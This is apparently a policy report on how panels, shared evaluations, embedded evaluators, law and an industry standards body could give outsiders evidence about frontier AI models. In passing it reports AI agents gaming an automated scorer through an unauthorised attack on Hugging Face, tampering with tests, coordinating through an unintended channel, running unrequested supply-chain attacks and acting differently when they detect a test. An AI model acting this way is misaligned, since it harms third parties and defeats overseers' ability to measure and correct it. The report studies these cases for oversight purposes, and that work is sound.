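In the earlier example of the test budget, Developer A knew how much better its unreleased model did with $1,000 per attempt than with $100. Academics could measure that effect only on open-weight models. Giving A's employee a seat wouldn't get the panel these figures, because her contract forbids her to reveal them.

A panel could find out how the latest models perform by sending written questions to their developers. Suppose it asks five developers for their models' success rates on the same set of tasks, with a $100 limit and with a larger budget, and promises to publish only a summary. Four answer, and each reports that the success rate at least doubles with the larger budget. The panel can now advise the institution that a $100 limit would probably make models look much safer than they are. It also knows which company refused to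 answer, and if it had the EU panel's powers, it could ask the regulator to demand the figures.

Written answers can mislead, however. A developer that prefers the cheaper test could run the $1,000 attempts with poor tools, so that the extra money seems to make little difference. A panel of professors might not think to ask about the tools, and couldn't repeat the runs to check. Someone who had recently left a developer, or an evaluator from UK AISI, would probably ask about them. The EU panel can invite outsiders to thematic hearings, where its members could press for details. But the Commission publishes the hearings' conclusions, so companies will want to share their trade secrets separately, in confidence.

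Outsiders also don't know to ask some questions, and this gap is harder to fill. During this summer's tests at OpenAI, agents in separate runs coordinated through an internal software tool that wasn't meant for communication, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. If an outside panel had asked in the spring whether agents in different runs could talk to each other, OpenAI might have answered no in good faith. An engineer who had built such a test environment would have been more likely to suspect the tool.

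Panels have good reason to involve people who currently work at AI developers, but those people don't need a vote on the conclusions. A panel could invite engineers from several companies to a closed meeting, ask what had surprised them that year, and then write its findings without them. Engineers may hold back in front of competitors, so the panel should also talk to them one company at a time. Former employees could help the panel choose the questions.

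### What panels do well and badly

Panels are good at bringing scattered research together. The UN panel's preliminary report covers seven fields, from the economy to human rights, and cites more than 380 sources. It concludes that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A ministry in such a country would struggle to produce a similar overview on its own.

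Panels that take a broad view can also spot a risk before it causes serious harm. At a summit session in February 2026, Bengio singled out AI agents that run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN panel repeated the point about interacting agents in its preliminary report on 1 July. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month.

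The panel's later account of the attack, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, places the agents' misconduct at OpenAI between May and July, so some of it probably happened before the preliminary report came out. The panel had identified the general danger from published research, but it had no way of knowing that a real case might already be under way, and OpenAI may not have known either.

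Panels should also be good at identifying where experts disagree and why. The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreement, but its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues would prefer to see the competing views and the evidence for each. Drafters of a cyber standard would too, because they need to know which disagreements better data could settle.

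The UN panel has worked quickly for a scientific body. It published its first report just under four months after its first meeting, and it met online more than 60 times during the three months or so it spent working on the report. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three. But speed leaves less time for checking. Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack, as an "advance unedited version".

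That brief also shows how much a panel depends on other people's investigations. The panel used disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, a count that must come from OpenAI's own records. If OpenAI had not shared those records, the panel could have described the damage at Hugging Face but very little of what led to it.

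Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model and neglects corporate liability. The criticism is partly fair. The panel does say the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but calls the way developers train agents the graver concern. Its mandate bars it from recommending new liability rules, but it could have examined liability as an option, as it did with practices from aviation and nuclear power.

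Even a fast panel works more slowly than a team of testers. The UN panel published its brief about two months after the attack, and its next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027. UK AISI was able to publish its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement because it had the model and staff to test it. The UN panel has a mandate to review existing research, and its members have other jobs. A panel could help the proposed institution choose its test methods months in advance and review the results afterwards, but it could not find out in the week before a release whether a particular model can take over a company's network.

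## What do outsiders learn by testing models together with the companies?

In a shared evaluation, developers, governments or independent evaluators pool models, methods or results to produce new evidence, whereas advisory panels assess evidence that others have gathered. Shared evaluations are also the most regular way for outsiders to get access to unreleased models. How much they learn depends on the terms of access, and so far developers have set most of those terms.

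### The steps of a shared evaluation

The developer and the outside evaluators first agree on a question. Asking whether a model can finish 50 specific software tasks gives a clear answer and reveals few secrets. Asking whether the model has ever worked against its developer requires far more access and could reveal something neither side expected. While discussing the question, the developer learns what outsiders worry about, and the evaluators learn which topics the developer would rather avoid. Either side can withdraw, but the developer can usually still release the model.

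For a test in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access through an online interface to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Without this reasoning, evaluators can struggle to tell whether a model failed at a task or held back. A developer can refuse to share the reasoning, the less restricted version or both.

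OpenAI helped with elicitation by giving outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool. Some knowledge of elicitation is tacit, so evaluators have to question the company's engineers during the test, and a busy engineer can withhold it without refusing a request. Evaluators can also work some of it out themselves. The AI Security Institute, working with the security firm Irregular, found that larger budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks, the kind of effect Developer A kept secret in the secondment example.

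Scoring takes more judgement than it seems to. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 60 of 1,000 attempts, but 40 of those successes involve tampering with the test software. Its success rate is 6 percent if evaluators count all 60 and 2 percent if they exclude the 40, and the limit in our example standard is 5 percent. Excluding them seems fair, but tampering with a test also shows some skill at hacking. Evaluators need complete logs to notice the tampering.

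The developer then reviews the draft. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post before publication. Lawyers have a reason to check for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of its post, but readers don't know whether the review changed anything.

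Evaluators also withhold information when they publish. In 2024 UK AISI chose not to publish its methods or detailed results, so that nobody could use them to manipulate its tests, according to the trade association techUK (2024). That is a good reason, but it means other governments learn little unless the institute shares more with them privately. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to agree to testing if they knew that institutes would share the results. The proposed institution would exist partly to share results, so it should expect developers to raise this concern early.

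### What government institutes have found

UK AISI and CAISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. By the end of that year, they had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed this year to let the US government test their models. Developers also benefit, because a state body can use national-security information to design tests, and no company knows as much about hostile hackers or weapons programmes.

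UK AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models, although nobody had asked it to. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, put the rate at 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. An ordinary customer would probably have hit those filters and learned much less.

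The institutes can do some joint work without a developer's agreement. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. UK AISI also found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A team that practises only on open models will therefore be preparing for cyber capabilities roughly four to seven months behind the frontier.

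Testing also creates risks. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI this year, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. METR also had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer that refuses to send its model's weights to an outside tester may be hiding something, but it may also have a legitimate security concern.

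On 12 October UK AISI published a plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which covers the technical practices that it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will develop them with industry and others. Shared testing could feed into this work fairly directly. UK AISI has attacked the internal monitoring systems of frontier companies to find their weaknesses, so it can recommend a defence that worked at one company without naming the company. (With so few developers, the others might guess.)

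### Tests run by several countries

The safety institutes' international network runs joint exercises to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test. The pilot in November 2024 used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and covered academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The institutes found that small differences in set-up could change the results.

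A second exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers and automated graders disagreed about some answers, however, which makes the differences between languages harder to interpret. For example, a grader that misreads Swahili may count a harmful answer as a refusal, making the model look safer in Swahili than it is.

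The third exercise, which UK AISI described in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice for evaluations.

These exercises give an institute in a small country practice that it could hardly get alone. Participants learn much less about unreleased models, since they have relied heavily on models that they can all run. But an international standard would need this groundwork, because if two institutes test the same model under the cyber standard and get 3 percent and 7 percent, the developer will ask for the one that got 3 percent next time.

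### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They looked for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and abilities that could undermine safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the other could test the models' own behavior.

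Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions as its own models. It found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at putting legitimate instructions ahead of conflicting ones and at recognising their own uncertainty. They did less well against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training. On tests for scheming (pursuing hidden aims), they did especially well or especially badly, depending on the test.

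Few outsiders could have matched the two companies' skill at elicitation. A rival also has a motive to find faults, although companies that expect to test each other again have a motive to be polite. Neither company had to show the other an unreleased model. By the time they published, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and each said its new one was better. The exercise is a useful precedent for the proposed institution to let rivals criticise each other's elicitation, provided that somebody else chooses the models and publishes the results.

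### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with this kind of access stays for a long time and can investigate an unexpected result without negotiating a new test. By late November one arrangement came close to this description.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report published by CNA. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined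 redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the third of three tiers the company is developing. In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A government that hears a developer has embedded evaluators should therefore ask which tier they are in.

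OpenAI named its first four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi collected their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to |
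| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Covers one training run; a second, broader assessment still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

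Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If employees outside the approved list contact Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

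Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. Apollo could check the monitoring records, but only if they fall within the agreed scope. If they don't and OpenAI won't confirm the outage, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't disclose the outage.

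Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal. OpenAI also promised Apollo that it would not withhold information merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI may still withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Almost any detail of how a company trains its best model could count as intellectual property, so the right to complain publicly may protect Apollo better than the promise does.

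thezvi reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company had retreated from Altman's pledge. They had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whoever was right about the dismissals, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the part of the job most like an inspection.

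The pilots are still worth having. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether the company's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to earn rewards by cheating, which outsiders can't judge from a model's final scores alone.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best picture so far of what outsiders can learn inside a developer after a serious incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in July and August. OpenAI gave them the messages its agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. The three investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

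The access changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had originally reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The investigators concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents joined the attack, some after recognising that it went beyond their assignment. A standard requiring better protection for the answers would therefore not have addressed the agents' main reason for the attack.

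With more data, the investigators also corrected their mistakes. They first thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a project phase, but on their third visit they discovered it was an agent's name.

The original plan was for METR to spend two days on site, and OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR described the gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check how complete these were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. If agents missing from the transcripts had written a fifth of the messages, about 20 would have had no match. The investigators estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well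 over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't reveal activity that was missing from both.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be enough. A standards body would want answers to all four. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

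METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and it could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also admitted they knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

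Another weakness, unrelated to OpenAI's terms, was that the investigators relied on the model they were investigating. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the incident. They saw the model make errors and adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An international institution would face the same difficulty with any large incident and would benefit from using models from a different developer as a check.

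### Who pays, and how few evaluators there are

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That is more than IFP's estimate of the annual cost of a technical employee at CAISI. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. A public body could pay for the credits, but it would still need the developer to raise the limit if it used the same model.

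Other evaluators have closer financial ties. Anthropic is directly funding work by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that Accenture would seem to break. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four evaluators. Goodfire declined, thezvi reported, but it could become a takeover target again.

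Independent funding helps. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the firms they inspect don't choose and pay them. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months this year, so it can afford to forgo developers' fees. It still needs their cooperation, and it acknowledged in the Hugging Face report that its work depends on good relationships with companies.

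This dependence hasn't stopped METR from criticising the companies. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that speeds up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models, and METR thought the survey's small sample and broad questions told readers little about the overall risk. Anthropic had given METR evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether the company was right to keep this evidence out of the report. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly reject a company's argument while readers still can't check all of the evidence.

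A further problem is that companies rely on the same few outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its models had been tested by the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs. A year later, METR and Apollo were among OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, and METR was also embedded at Anthropic. If METR's methods miss some kind of misbehaviour, they will probably miss it at both companies. METR's staff also learn secrets from rival companies, much as the borrowed engineer did in the previous example. The proposed institution would gain a lot by hiring METR as a contractor, but METR would already owe confidentiality to the developers under review.

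### Developers who know the test

Developers also learn from shared evaluations, which can make the next test misleading. Suppose outside evaluators try 100 harmful prompts on a model and 30 get past its safeguards. They share those 30 with the developer, who trains the model to refuse them. When the evaluators repeat the test, none of the 100 prompts gets through, but 20 out of 100 new prompts of the same kind might still succeed. The model has improved, but by far less than the repeated test suggests, even if nobody cheated.

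The usual remedy is to publish the method and keep the tasks secret. UK AISI shares many of its tools as open-source software, so outsiders can examine how its tests run. But secret tasks become less useful over time, because a developer that hosts a test on its own machines may be able to see the questions, and its engineers will remember the results. The institution would have to keep paying for new tasks.

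Models can also recognise a test. UK AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Apollo and OpenAI have shown in joint research that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A model may therefore pass a test and behave differently in ordinary use, even if its developer never saw the test. This is one of the best arguments for embedded evaluators, who can examine records of what models did when working for the company's own staff.

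### Would a legal right of access be better?

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the lack of a legal right to test models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

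The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and UK AISI would supply the evidence. In September, Parliament's human rights committee had also asked for a statutory AI oversight body, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

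Keeping the tester separate from the regulator may help engineers speak more freely, because the tester can't punish their employer. But the separation would only help if UK AISI could keep some of what it heard to itself, and a regulator would struggle to accept that after a serious accident. The committee also recognises that most developers of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then release it later in Britain or not at all.

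The EU already has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it works in practice.

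California has chosen disclosure instead. Its law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but gives officials no general right to test a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group that Scott Singer led, defends this approach as a first step. Companies hold much of the expertise, Singer and colleagues argue, so the state lets them design their own precautions and gathers evidence for later laws. They also want stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, which suggests that the "verify" half is still weak. (One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.)

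METR's investigation shows that a legal right to records would help an inspector but wouldn't replace a company's cooperation. An inspector with that right could have demanded the 1,196 transcripts on the first day, and could have asked about safeguards and repairs whether or not OpenAI agreed. But she would have had to know what to ask for. The investigators learned how OpenAI had put the data together by talking to its researchers, who found time for them in an unusually busy period. A company that expects a fine may tell its staff to answer the exact question and add nothing. OpenAI could realistically fear a fine, since California sued it in November and cited the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

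A sensible law would therefore require developers to provide at least the model, the logs and interviews with staff, and let them offer more. It would also have to cover models used for research, development or prototyping, which the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes until a company puts them on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the Commission might have had no right to test it. The Commons committee wants its safeguards to apply during development too, which would close that gap in Britain, but only for developers against which Britain can enforce its rules.

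## Should companies write the safety standards themselves?

Without waiting for a law, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision. If it opens soon, it could have staff and working tests years before governments agree on the proposed institution. That institution would then have to adopt the companies' standards, rewrite them or compete with them.

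### From an essay to a plan

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published in July 2026 while he was running Google DeepMind. He called for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Hassabis stepped down in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

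Developers would at first submit new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would decide which models count as frontier by setting minimum scores on a list of benchmarks, and exempt models that scored lower. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

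Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. He accepted that the body would begin by writing its tests in consultation with the developers, but wanted it eventually to produce its own held-out tests, which the developers wouldn't have seen. He gave no date for that change, and the developers paying for the body would have little reason to hurry it. In the essay he asked only for a board that includes independent experts and people from the open-source community, but in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority.

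The heads of the other two companies favored different kinds of oversight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from day one to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum, similar to the IAEA, that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets as leverage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

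For a while the US government looked likely to take part. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised reporting by The Information that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and that the companies went ahead without federal oversight.

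The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The companies are also considering whether it should test models itself. They have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive, as ETV Bharat reported. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

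By early December none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Hassabis promoted his proposal again that month. Almost everything else, including the name, the functions and the loss of federal oversight, comes from anonymous sources. The Authority is still a plan, and its founders could change any part of it.

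Six companies, including these three, have set firmer dates under a separate accord, a voluntary 308-word document signed at the White House in September. They aim to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The first auditors will therefore probably start work before the body meant to certify them exists. Without a common standard, they will have to judge each company largely by its own rules, and their reports on different companies won't be comparable. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called this kind of self-policing "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

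### What FINRA has and the Authority would lack

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit organisation funded mainly by its members' fees. But its power over them comes from federal law, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join and gives the SEC control over how FINRA uses that power.

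| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade securities for the public | Apparently voluntary |
| Rules | The SEC approves most changes and can impose its own | No government approval |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Unpublished; Hassabis wanted an independent majority |
| Money | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Probably a few developers |
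| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC | Not set out |

The most important feature of FINRA that the Authority would lack is compulsory membership. A firm that FINRA expels can generally no longer deal with the public, whereas a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. If three members shared the costs equally, one member's departure would also cut the budget by a third. No brokerage can threaten FINRA this way, because FINRA has thousands of members and they can't leave without giving up their business.

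Even with these powers, FINRA has many critics. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn reported that in its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," FINRA labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it isn't neutral, but it used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

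A majority of public governors doesn't guarantee that a board will follow the public's priorities either. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change and the board moves away from those priorities. For example, a professor who joins as an independent expert might start consulting for a developer two years later while still occupying a public seat.

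The three companies already belong to a looser organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023 to share safety practices. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) quotes an article by the legal writer Mark Thomas, who argues that the Forum could grow into a body like FINRA but lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Authority, as reported, would lack the same three things. It might write more detailed standards than the Forum and pay more people to work on them, but its members would remain free to ignore it.

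Congress could have a federal agency oversee a private body that writes AI safety rules, and that agency wouldn't have to be the SEC. Under a 2020 law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises a private body that writes safety rules for horse racing, so Kahn is not quite right to describe the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. A similar law for AI could start from rules the companies had already tried out.

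### Speed, money and talent

Companies could move faster than an international negotiation. Hassabis spoke of opening within months. Robinson pointed out that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart, so a standard that takes three years to write may describe tools nobody uses any more. A body that revises its tests every quarter has a better chance of keeping up.

Companies could easily afford to write the standards. Half of one percent of OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 would be $80 million, nearly as much as UK AISI receives in a year and eight times CAISI's budget. CAISI also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so the public alternative in the United States is weak. This is partly a choice, though, because Congress could fund CAISI properly.

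The Authority could pay developers' salaries without asking the UN General Assembly for an exception, and its members could lend it engineers for as long as they liked. They could also give it their unreleased models and records of near misses, which they may be more willing to show to an organisation they control than to a regulator that can fine them.

All this makes the Authority an attractive place to work out methods. But it would recruit from the same small pool as everyone else, and every evaluator it hired from UK AISI, METR or CAISI would leave fewer people to check the companies from outside. It would also hold information about unreleased models from several rival companies, which Nguyen and colleagues warn would make it a very tempting target for spies.

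Having members fund the Authority creates a familiar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and a tough agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to developers paying for their own evaluators. The parallel is imperfect because the Authority's members would have no rival to switch to, at least at first, but they could still cut its budget.

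Supporters can reply that the voluntary stage is only a first step. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a precise plan for making the tests compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met them. Hassabis's version at least included a way to make the tests compulsory, through access to the American market. Companies can't promise that step without the government, because only the state can bar a model that fails from the market.

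### The companies left out, and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported. Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with his stated support for guardrails.

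The cyber standard in the first section shows how a sensible rule could hurt a smaller company. Suppose the Authority requires 100 attempts on each of the ten secret networks, with $1,000 of computing power per attempt. One evaluation then costs $1 million, and if the re-test rule applies ten times a year, the company pays $10 million annually. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a company with a few hundred employees might release fewer models. Axios pointed out that the large developers also have the lawyers and security teams that certification requires.

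Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would spare most small firms. But the Authority would set the threshold, and its members would be the companies above it. A smaller rival would face the full cost once it built a model good enough to compete with them. A standard-setter could reduce this problem by basing test fees on revenue, without making the tests easier to pass.

Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", business slang for creating barriers to keep competitors away.

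Ferguson's suspicion is easier to justify for some kinds of coordination than for others. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and three developers who agree on how to count a successful attack in a test are doing the same. But if they agree to hold back every model that succeeds in more than 5 percent of its attempts, they are promising one another to keep products off the market, even though doing so may well protect the public. A joint slowdown, which Hassabis included among the body's possible tasks, would be even more open to that suspicion.

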